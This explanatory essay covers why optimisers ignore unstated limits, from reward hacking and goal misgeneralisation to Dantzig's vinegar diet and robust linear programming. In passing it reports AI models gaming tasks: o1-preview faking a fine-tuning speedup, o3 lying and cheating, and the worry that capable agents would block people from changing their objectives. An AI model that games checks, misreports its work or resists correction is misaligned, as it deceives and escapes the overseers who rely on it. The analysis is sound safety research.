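# What builders of reinforcement learning and planning systems have learned about optimisers that ignore unstated limits

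## What does it mean to call an optimiser ruthless by default?

An optimiser is a program that searches for the choice that scores best on a measure its designers supplied. Optimisers schedule airline crews, steer robots, play Go and pick the next video in a feed. The people who build them have long traded stories about programs that reached a high score in a way nobody wanted, sometimes by wrecking something the designers hadn't thought to tell them to protect. Some AI safety researchers treat those stories as evidence about how far more capable systems would behave.

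### A robot told only to be quick

For example, a robot might carry coffee from a kitchen to the desks in an office. Its designers want fast deliveries, so they subtract one point for every second a cup is on its way. The robot's objective is its expected total points, which it maximises by making each trip as short as possible. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, such as turning left at a particular desk or braking.

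Designers have two main ways of getting from an objective to good actions. In reinforcement learning, the robot starts by moving more or less at random and collecting points, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher totals more likely. In planning, the robot has a model that predicts what each action will lead to, such as a map plus estimates of its own speed. It tries sequences of actions inside the model, adds up the predicted points and carries out the sequence with the highest total. Many systems combine the two. In both, the designers' wishes affect the outcome only through the points and the setting they have built.

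The designers also care about things they did not score. David Poole and Alan Mackworth use a very similar robot in *Social Impact*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook. The robot should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. These limits are side constraints, which people want the robot to respect while it pursues the objective, whether or not anyone has written them down. Side constraints are hard to specify partly because they have exceptions, like the ants, that people rarely spell out. Poole and Mackworth add that a robot can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to list them all for each task.

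Suppose a robot loses one point for every second it takes to reach a desk. The straight route takes 40 seconds and crosses a cat's tail, while the detour takes 43, so the robot goes straight. If hitting the cat would also jam a wheel for ten seconds, the straight route would take 50 seconds and the robot would take the detour. It would look careful with cats, but the cat enters its calculation only as a delay. If the collision delayed the robot by only two seconds, it would drive over the tail again.

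### Byrnes's claim

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes argues that this robot is typical of its kind. The essay is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Byrnes works on the safety of future AI that would learn roughly as he thinks the brain does.

Byrnes asks how an AI that could run an innovative company for years, or invent a new science, would find the actions it needed, since random choice would almost never hit upon them. He thinks only two explanations work in practice, though some of his readers dispute this. One is imitative learning, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do and then have it do that. He credits the abilities of today's large language models almost entirely to imitation, so he does not expect those models to be ruthless by default. The other is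 what he calls consequentialism, which amounts to having desires about how the future turns out and searching for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning belong here. He writes that the whole point of both fields is to find actions that maximise an objective "by any means available".

He says that people who built such systems in the 2010s or earlier, before language models took over, will report from experience that the algorithms, if they work at all, are "ruthless by default", and that making them gentler takes deliberate effort from the programmers. He considers how to do this for a very capable system an unsolved problem. He calls the algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because a strong optimiser turns a mild objective into a harsh one. If the objective is for a person to be happy, forcibly drugging them becomes a possible strategy. If the designers penalise lying, the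 system learns to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes himself sets several limits on the claim. He is content for ruthless optimisers to play chess or design chips. He regards human beings as proof that reinforcement learning and planning can produce a mind that cares about others, since evolution gave people social instincts. He hopes engineers will find an equivalent. He also grants that engineers have repeatedly fixed bad behaviour in these systems, but he thinks they could do so because the systems ran in confined settings, where programmers could always respond to an exploit by patching it.

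### What "ruthless" implies

To call an optimiser ruthless by default is to claim that it gives no weight to anything outside its objective unless its designers add it. This doesn't imply cruelty, although "ruthless" suggests it and "sociopath" suggests it more strongly. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described the same idea a decade earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), without using words for character. They wrote that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the rest, and that an agent optimising it might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

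In Byrnes's account, a ruthless agent is one that lacks concern for anyone else. It need not be malicious: the coffee robot gains nothing by hurting the cat and would not go out of its way to do so. Byrnes allows that a ruthless agent can also blunder, hold inconsistent preferences, or pursue something other than the exact reward its programmers wrote. For example, a chess program that loses most of its games still gives no weight to its opponent's feelings.

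So behaviour alone can mislead. A better check is to hold the score fixed, change something outside it, and see whether the agent's choice changes. The robot that goes round the cat to protect its wheel looks considerate but fails this check. It is just as easy to mistake an error for ruthlessness. A robot that knocks over a vase because it misjudged the gap would have done the same under an objective that heavily penalised breaking vases.

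### Four failures that people run together

Stories about badly behaved optimisers mix several kinds of failure, and they differ in what they imply about ruthlessness.

The coffee robot ignores an unstated limit when it delivers the coffee quickly, as its designers asked, but harms the cat. Amodei and colleagues call this kind of harm a negative side effect. In their example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. A penalty for breaking the vase would discourage that, but it wouldn't stop the robot from damaging the electrical sockets or the walls. They suggest that the designer's instruction should have been closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

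An optimiser can also exploit a flaw in the objective itself, so that the score rises while the task goes undone. Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot could leave no undelivered mail by throwing it all in the garbage. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind blog post that Byrnes cites as his evidence, defines this behaviour as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its cases, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The height of that face was a proxy, a measurable quantity standing in for what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked as it should.

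Reward hacking is specification gaming of a reward signal by a system that trained on it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J for the total reward a policy can expect. A proxy is unhackable if raising J under the proxy can never lower J under the true reward. It is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

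J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

Throwing the mail away is π here, and delivering it slowly is π′.

Errors in a model or simulator give an optimiser something else to exploit. If the coffee robot's map shows an open doorway where the building has a glass door, the route through the glass looks fastest, and a thorough search will find it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, describe the same weakness in training inside a learned simulation, which can easily produce a policy that looks good there but fails in the actual environment, usually because it leads to states far from the data used to build the simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition to match Skalse's. With the reward held fixed, two models of how the world responds to actions form an exploitable pair if one ranks π above π′ and the other ranks π′ above π. This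 can happen even when the objective is flawless, as with the robot that hits the glass, arrives late and so lowers its own score.

Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, can occur without a mistake in the objective or in any model. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which reaching a coin earns the only reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end, dodging obstacles as well as before. They had learned to go right, which had worked as well as going for the coin during training. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward.

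In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from incompetence. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and accumulated negative reward.

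These failures can look identical from the outside. Shah and colleagues also had an agent earn reward by chopping trees in a small simulated world, where trees grew back more slowly the fewer were left. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long stretch. A better maximiser of the same reward would have chopped sustainably, which earned the most over time, and the agent eventually learned to do so. Although the deforestation looks like ruthless harvesting, Shah and colleagues count it as goal misgeneralisation because early training had rewarded every gain in chopping speed.

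Researchers also classify such behaviour differently. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a bug in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues classify this as specification gaming because they count the training environment as part of the specification. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts from researchers, treats flawed rewards and broken environment constraints separately.

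People used the vocabulary more loosely once language models began to cheat. When users reported that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, lied and cheated in ordinary use, many of them called it reward hacking. Byrnes objected that a model receives no reward while in use. o3 might have earned reward by cheating during training, which would count as reward hacking. Or its training might have been cheat-proof but pushed the model towards ruthless consequentialism, which later led it to cheat. He suspected that people were confusing the two ideas because they feel similar.

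*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post that cites his complaint, gives the phenomena separate names. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens in training, when a system earns high reward for behaviour its developers did not want. Task gaming happens when a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it. For example, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, without changing what the program did. Instead, o1-preview rewrote the program to copy an existing model and add random noise, so that the copy would look fine-tuned. A model can cheat like this even if its training reward had no fault, and a faulty reward can produce flattery in a model that never cheats at a task. The post recommends using "reward hacking" only for the training case.

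### Three claims to test

Byrnes's appeal to practitioners contains three claims, and any of them could fail while the others stand:

1. Disregard for whatever the objective leaves out is the default.
2. The experience of people who built these systems shows it.
3. The fixes those people used will not carry over to much more capable agents.

Anecdotes alone cannot show whether optimisers are ruthless by default. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, but people write down what surprised them, and few record the projects where nothing odd happened. A fair test needs a rough estimate of how often an ordinary objective in ordinary use leads an optimiser to break a limit. It also needs a definition of "default", because developers have usually adjusted a working system's reward many times before anyone else sees it.

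Many reports from experience describe optimisers behaving in unintended ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue", and Dharna and colleagues describe unexpected behaviour as commonplace in modern AI. But it is unclear which types of failure these reports describe. The blog post that Byrnes cites deals mainly with flawed objectives, where the system scores well without doing the task. Indifference to everything unscored shows most clearly when the system does the task but harms something else in the process. Each report therefore needs sorting by type of failure before it counts for or against Byrnes.

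The claim about fixes covers several different tools. A penalty subtracts points from the objective. If the coffee robot loses 20 points per spill, it will still spill whenever that saves more than 20 seconds. A hard constraint rules out every route that breaks the limit, however much time it would save. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action the robot proposes and replaces any that would break a limit. Imitation learning trains the robot on recordings of human couriers, who went round the cat without being told to.

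Byrnes worries about open-ended agents, whose possible actions and situations nobody can list in advance. He expects patches and restrictions to fail once such an agent is capable enough to plan around them. He thinks imitation is safer but cannot take a system far beyond what people have already done, so he expects developers to eventually turn to something else.

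## Why does maximising an objective push what it leaves out to extremes?

An optimiser that gives no weight to something will not necessarily damage it. The coffee robot gives no weight to the colour of the office walls, and the walls stay white. Damage is systematic only when the unscored thing takes up time, money, space or something else that the optimiser could use to raise its score. Then everything the optimiser takes from it raises the score, and the objective sets no limit on how much it takes.

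Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell wrote "often" rather than "always", and a small example helps show when this happens.

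### Ten hours and two jobs

Suppose the coffee robot also waters the office plants. It works ten hours a day, spending *a* hours on coffee and *b* hours on plants, so *a* + *b* = 10. Its designers score only the coffee. The office staff want both, and the first hours of each job matter most, so let the true value be ln *a* + ln *b*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly as its input grows and falls without limit as its input approaches zero.

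| Hours on coffee (a) | Hours on plants (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts at two hours of coffee, optimisation helps at first, raising the true value from 2.77 to 3.22 at five hours. The true value then falls. It is back to 2.77 at eight hours, and beyond that the office would have been better off leaving the robot at two. As a nears 10, the true value falls without limit. The score rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the score would not see that the true value falls after five hours.

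At a = 9, moving another six minutes from plants to coffee raises the coffee's contribution to the true value by about 0.01 and lowers the plants' contribution by about 0.11. The robot's objective includes only the gain from coffee, so the robot would keep moving time to coffee even if only one minute of watering were left.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, each with a lowest possible value. A continuous utility function U gives the true value of a state and rises with every attribute, because people want more of each. The possible states are those with C ≤ 0, where C is another continuous function that rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches this limit, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot receives a proxy utility that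 depends on fewer than L attributes, and it keeps increasing this proxy until it reaches the highest feasible score, or indefinitely if there is no highest score.

Their first theorem makes Russell's remark precise. If the process settles on some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Suppose one of these attributes were above its minimum. The robot could then lower that attribute slightly, which would allow the robot to raise one that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

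Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad. If the office valued coffee and plants at a + b, every split of the ten hours would be worth 10, so neglecting the plants would not reduce the total value.

Their second theorem gives the condition under which the outcome is ruinous. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves people below u, however low u is. Conversely, if the condition fails, a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

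Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the shared limit it uses. If sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows, then, under some technical assumptions about U and C, the set is compact. The requirement that an omitted attribute can fall low enough matters just as much in practice. If a timer guaranteed the plants one hour of watering, the office's utility could never fall below 2.20. With two guaranteed hours, it would finish at 2.77, where it started.

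"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its theorem with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and a cap on the sum of their squares represents users' limited attention. When the recommender optimises a proxy containing only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. These results are calculated from the model and use no data from a real recommender.

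The theorem assumes that every attribute competes with every other, that the proxy never changes and that the robot optimises to the end. If a person can instead replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time scoring the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, true utility rises in every round, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the interval. Engineers do something similar when they patch a reward after seeing an exploit. The result also requires that the robot never interferes with the person's ability to change the proxy, which Byrnes doubts will hold for very capable agents.

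### Almost any proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues dropped the assumption about competing attributes and asked which proxies are hackable. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some worse policy above a better one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that scores only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that scores the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. It sometimes gives two plans the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse plan higher.

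That holds only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If it can also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. For example, a policy that cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has a lower expected proxy score, 0.9, but a higher expected true reward, 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions with any probabilities), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving all policies the same value. Roughly, if the proxy ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently, a small change in the probabilities can make the proxy prefer the worse one. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum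 on the proxy does not help. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy whose ranking is not identical to the true one.

The theorem says that a bad pair of policies exists, but a training run may never come near it. The pair might also be no cause for concern, such as an agent that washes dishes and one that neglects the dishes but solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that people had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a more useful definition would first require the proxy to be a reasonable one, and would then set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. Leaving out only minor things therefore doesn't guarantee that an objective is safe, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often doing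 so will cause harm.

### The best of many estimates is partly luck

Even an objective that omits nothing can mislead if the optimiser has to estimate it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of a decision-maker choosing among three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because choosing the highest favours whichever option was most overestimated.

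The gap grows as the search covers more options. The best of ten such estimates averages about 1.5, the best of a hundred about 2.5 and the best of a thousand about 3.2, while the true value stays at zero. The gap shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported, in a correction to their original figures, that the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 when they are three units apart.

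Overestimating an option's value is a milder problem than choosing a harmful one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true reward rises with the proxy, but only by the fraction Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) of any increase. If the two variances are equal and the averages are zero, an option that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average, but it is still a better choice than one that scores 2. Noise of this kind makes the search less effective, but it can't make more optimisation do worse on average than less.

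Searching more options can lead to a worse choice when the value estimates for some options are less accurate than for others. Say the coffee robot knows that one familiar route is worth exactly 1. It also has estimates for some unfamiliar routes, which are all truly worth 0, and the errors in those estimates have a standard deviation of 1. With three unfamiliar routes, the robot picks the familiar one about 60% of the time. With a hundred, at least one estimate is almost always above 1, so the robot nearly always leaves the good route for a worthless one.

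Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the decision-maker moves each estimate towards what they would have expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. How well this works depends on how well the decision-maker knows the size of the errors. Operations researchers have dealt with a related weakness in linear programs, where small errors in the data can spoil the optimal plan.

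### More optimisation, more harm

These arguments all suggest that damage should grow as the optimiser gets stronger, and two studies from 2022 measured this. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the intended one. They varied the agents' strength mainly through the size of the neural networks, which they changed by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the task. In some tasks they also varied the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

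The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size. One of the sudden drops came in a simulation of cars joining a highway, where the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the main road slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely and average speed rose, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

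The COVID task is a closer example of an unstated limit. Its reward covered infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political damage. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, before the public could see much sign of an outbreak. This kept infections and the severity of restrictions low on average, but it was politically damaging.

The type of mistake in the reward seems to have mattered. Four of the rewards had the right ingredients but gave one too little weight, and by Pan and colleagues' summary only one of these led to a fall. Four others used different ingredients from the true reward, and three of these led to a fall. Nine cases are too few to settle this. Five out of nine is also not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail, since Pan and colleagues wrote these ones to be wrong. The experiment does show that a stronger agent can turn a tolerable mistake into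 a bad one, even when the proxy and the true reward mostly rise and fall together.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect more finely in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model against its scores. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimised against the proxies using either best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

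In both, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original. The gold score then followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Independent, normally distributed noise would have flattened the curve without turning it down, so the fall implies something worse than the simplest form of the optimiser's curse.

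Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more comparisons, delayed the peak or raised it. Making the language model larger had less effect than the traffic experiment might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of optimising strength. In Pan and colleagues' tasks a bigger network made new strategies available, whereas here both models could already write fluent answers, so the result depended on how far training pushed them.

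Later work has found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the answers. The decline remained after correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers. Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from that gap.

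### When the push is weak or absent

In four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, the faulty reward did no harm. In one of these, they rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's ordinary score, which comes partly from shooting enemies. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, and the game score rose along with the faulty reward. Similarly, the coffee robot would avoid the cat if hitting it would jam the robot's wheel. This protection lasts only while pursuing the stated objective also serves what it leaves out. Some of the Riverraid agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe without reaching any checkpoints.

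Often an objective doesn't conflict with what it leaves out. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because driving fast through puddles minimises travel time. They distinguish side effects that a system can avoid while still doing its task from those it can't, as when every road to the destination has puddles. If a dry road is just as quick, the car may still take the wet one, because its objective rates the two equally and it has to break the tie arbitrarily. Even a tiny penalty for puddles would then make it choose the dry road.

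Weak search also protects people. The faulty score is a good guide on the way from two hours of coffee to five, and along the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Many useful systems may operate only in this range. Some researchers propose keeping them there, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among the works that discuss limiting optimisation for this reason.

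A modest target might seem to achieve the same thing. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post replying to Russell's remark, considers an AI that should make exactly 15 widgets rather than as many as possible. Ordinary work would get it to 15, with no need for extremes. But suppose its reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets it makes. If chance events affect production, its expected reward is

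−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

Ordinary work takes care of the second term, but the first still rewards making the output unusually steady, for instance by building spare capacity or taking control of suppliers. An agent that can sign contracts and move money has many more ways to act on that incentive than a program that can only schedule machines in one factory.

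## What did operations researchers find when they let the optimiser decide?

Programs that schedule factory machines belong to operations research, which uses mathematics to plan production, transport, staffing and much else. Its basic tool is the linear program, in which a planner writes down a quantity to maximise or minimise and a list of limits, and an algorithm finds the best plan within those limits. The American mathematician George Dantzig devised the standard algorithm, the simplex method, in 1947.

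A memoir of Dantzig from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) writes the problem as

minimise cx, subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0.

Here x is the plan, a list of amounts such as how much of each food to buy. The list c holds the price of one unit of each food, so cx is the total bill, which is the objective. The table A records how much a unit of each food contributes to each requirement, and b lists the requirements. "Linear" means every unit of a given food costs the same and contributes the same amount.

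The limits in a linear program are hard constraints, but the program contains only the limits that somebody wrote down.

### Why the best plan lies at a corner

The limits mark out a region of allowed plans with flat sides and sharp corners. If a small change to a plan inside this region lowers the bill, repeating the change lowers it by the same amount, because every unit counts equally. The savings continue until the plan reaches a limit. Moving along that limit may save more, until the plan reaches another. If the bill stays the same along an edge, the end of the edge is as good as the middle. So whenever a best plan exists, at least one is at a corner, and the simplex method only has to move from one corner to a better one.

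A small example in NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, part of an online introduction to optimisation, has three foods:

| Food | Cost per serving | Vitamin A | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | $0.18 | 107 | 72 |
| Milk | $0.23 | 500 | 121 |
| Bread | $0.05 | 0 | 65 |

A day's meals must supply at least 5,000 units of vitamin A and 2,000 calories. With no limit on servings, the cheapest answer is 10 servings of milk, about 12 of bread and no corn, for $2.91. This answer is a corner where three limits meet, with vitamin A and calories at their minimums and corn at zero. The guide also caps each food at 10 servings. With that cap, the cheapest answer is a different corner, with 10 servings each of milk and bread and 1.94 of corn, for $3.15.

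For linear programs, then, Russell's remark about extreme values is close to a theorem. The best corner meets several limits exactly, so a wrong or missing limit is quite likely to matter. A corner solution also uses few ingredients. If a diet has to meet nine requirements and nothing else, there is always a cheapest version with at most nine foods, even if the shop sells hundreds.

### Stigler's diet and Dantzig's

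The economist George Stigler worked on a larger version of this problem in *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945). The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes his paper and Dantzig's 1990 retrospective essay on the same problem. Stigler looked for the cheapest combination of 77 foods that met nine nutritional requirements from a 1943 report. There was no known method for finding the exact minimum, so he eliminated foods by trial and arrived at a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. The year's food included 285 pounds of dried navy beans and 111 pounds of cabbage. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators tested the simplex method on his figures. They found the true minimum, $39.69, after about 120 days of combined work.

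Stigler knew what his objective left out. Low-cost diets designed by professional dieticians cost two or three times as much as his because, he explained, the dieticians had allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. He also pointed out that his list omitted many nutrients the body needs. He thought it useful to work out the cost of bare physical needs separately from everything else, but he wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone".

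In the early 1950s, when Dantzig worked at the RAND Corporation in California, his doctor told him to lose weight. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and, because dieters are always hungry, decided to maximise the feeling of fullness. As a proxy for fullness, he used the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He fed data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 computer and told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever diet it produced.

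The first menu was a little odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so every gallon counted as solid food. This was a severe case of the optimizer's curse, in which the search picked, from 500 foods, the one whose value the data overstated most. Dantzig then removed vinegar from the list.

The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said none was needed because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day. He recalled this as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. Technical papers on handling such bounds followed in 1954 and 1955.

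Then the computer recommended two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, so they capped bran too. The next menu was almost identical, but it replaced the bran with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which is apparently nutritionally similar. Anne then took over and planned her own diet using some good ideas from the menus, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds on it.

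Dantzig was telling a funny story almost forty years later, so the exact quantities deserve some caution, but the order of events is still instructive. Correcting the vinegar entry fixed a factual error. The bouillon figures may have been accurate, but the model lacked a limit on salt that people observe without being told. The cubes also revealed a flaw in the proxy for fullness, since a food can be dry and heavy without being filling. Capping bran limited the amount of bran but didn't change whatever had made it attractive, so the best remaining solution used the nearest substitute. With 500 foods, this kind of patching could have gone on for a long time.

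Later modellers included such limits from the start. A teaching text for AMPL, a language for writing optimisation models, warns that a simple diet model needs extensive changes before its output is "even remotely acceptable". The text's general model gives every food a minimum and maximum number of packages, so anyone using it has to think about both.

### When the numbers are slightly wrong

Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is a mistake. Smaller errors in the data can also ruin an optimal plan, and the plan will look reasonable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust linear Optimization*, a chapter in the manual for the optimisation software MOSEK, give the example of a company that makes two drugs from an active agent. It can extract the agent from either of two raw materials:

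| | Price per kg | Agent per kg | Possible error in agent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material I | $100.00 | 0.01 g | 0.5% |
| Raw material II | $199.90 | 0.02 g | 2% |

A gram of the agent costs $10,000 from the first material and $9,995 from the second. That 0.05% difference is enough for the linear program to choose 439 kg of the second material and none of the first. The plan's projected profit is $8,820 on a budget of $100,000.

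If the second material turns out to be 2% weak, the company makes 2% fewer packs and its profit falls by about a fifth, to $6,929. The loss is so large because profit is a small difference between large sales and large costs. Planned sales are about $109,000, so losing 2% of them costs over $2,000, and the company has already paid for the raw material. If the material is as likely to be weak as strong, the average profit is a little under $7,900.

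Robust optimisation deals with this by requiring the plan to work for every value the data might take. Suppose a constraint says that a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ must not exceed b, and each aⱼ could be wrong by up to δⱼ in either direction. The planner replaces it with

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ| ≤ b.

The extra terms add up the worst-case effects of the errors. A larger amount xⱼ requires more margin for an error in aⱼ, so relying heavily on an uncertain number no longer improves the plan. The new problem is still equivalent to a linear program.

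In the drug example, the robust version uses the lowest possible agent content for each material. A gram of agent then costs about $10,050 from the first material and $10,200 from the second, so the company buys only the first. This plan guarantees a profit of $8,295. That is 6% less than the original plan's predicted profit, but about 5% more than the original plan would earn on average.

Assuming that every number takes its worst value at once can be too pessimistic, because random, independent errors partly cancel out. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski offer a second version, in which the margin is Ω times the standard deviation of the constraint's total error. For normally distributed errors, the chance of breaking the constraint is then at most exp(−Ω²/2), so setting Ω to about 5.2 limits that risk to roughly one in a million.

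### How often do optimal plans break?

To find out how common the problem was, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, went through NETLIB, a public library of linear programs that researchers use to test their software. They studied 90 problems. (The MOSEK manual gives the number as 94, but the study's own abstract and a later survey by the same two researchers both give 90.)

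In *Robust optimization* (2002), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe how they tested solutions to 90 problems from a library of optimisation problems. The library does not record which numbers are measurements, so they had to guess. They treated the coefficients in equality constraints as exact, along with simple fractions elsewhere. They assumed that a coefficient like −8.598819 described some physical process and that nobody could know it so precisely. They solved each problem, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the original solution still satisfied the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, it violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount. In PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables, the worst such change produced a violation of 450%.

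*Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2018) reports that when the data can be off by a larger amount, 1%, 27 of the 90 solutions severely violate a constraint. These counts, about 14% and 30%, are unusual in being out of a known total, and in both cases most of the programs had no severe violation. But they cover only constraints that a planner had written down, so they measure how fragile optimal plans are. They don't measure how often an optimal plan harms something that nobody mentioned.

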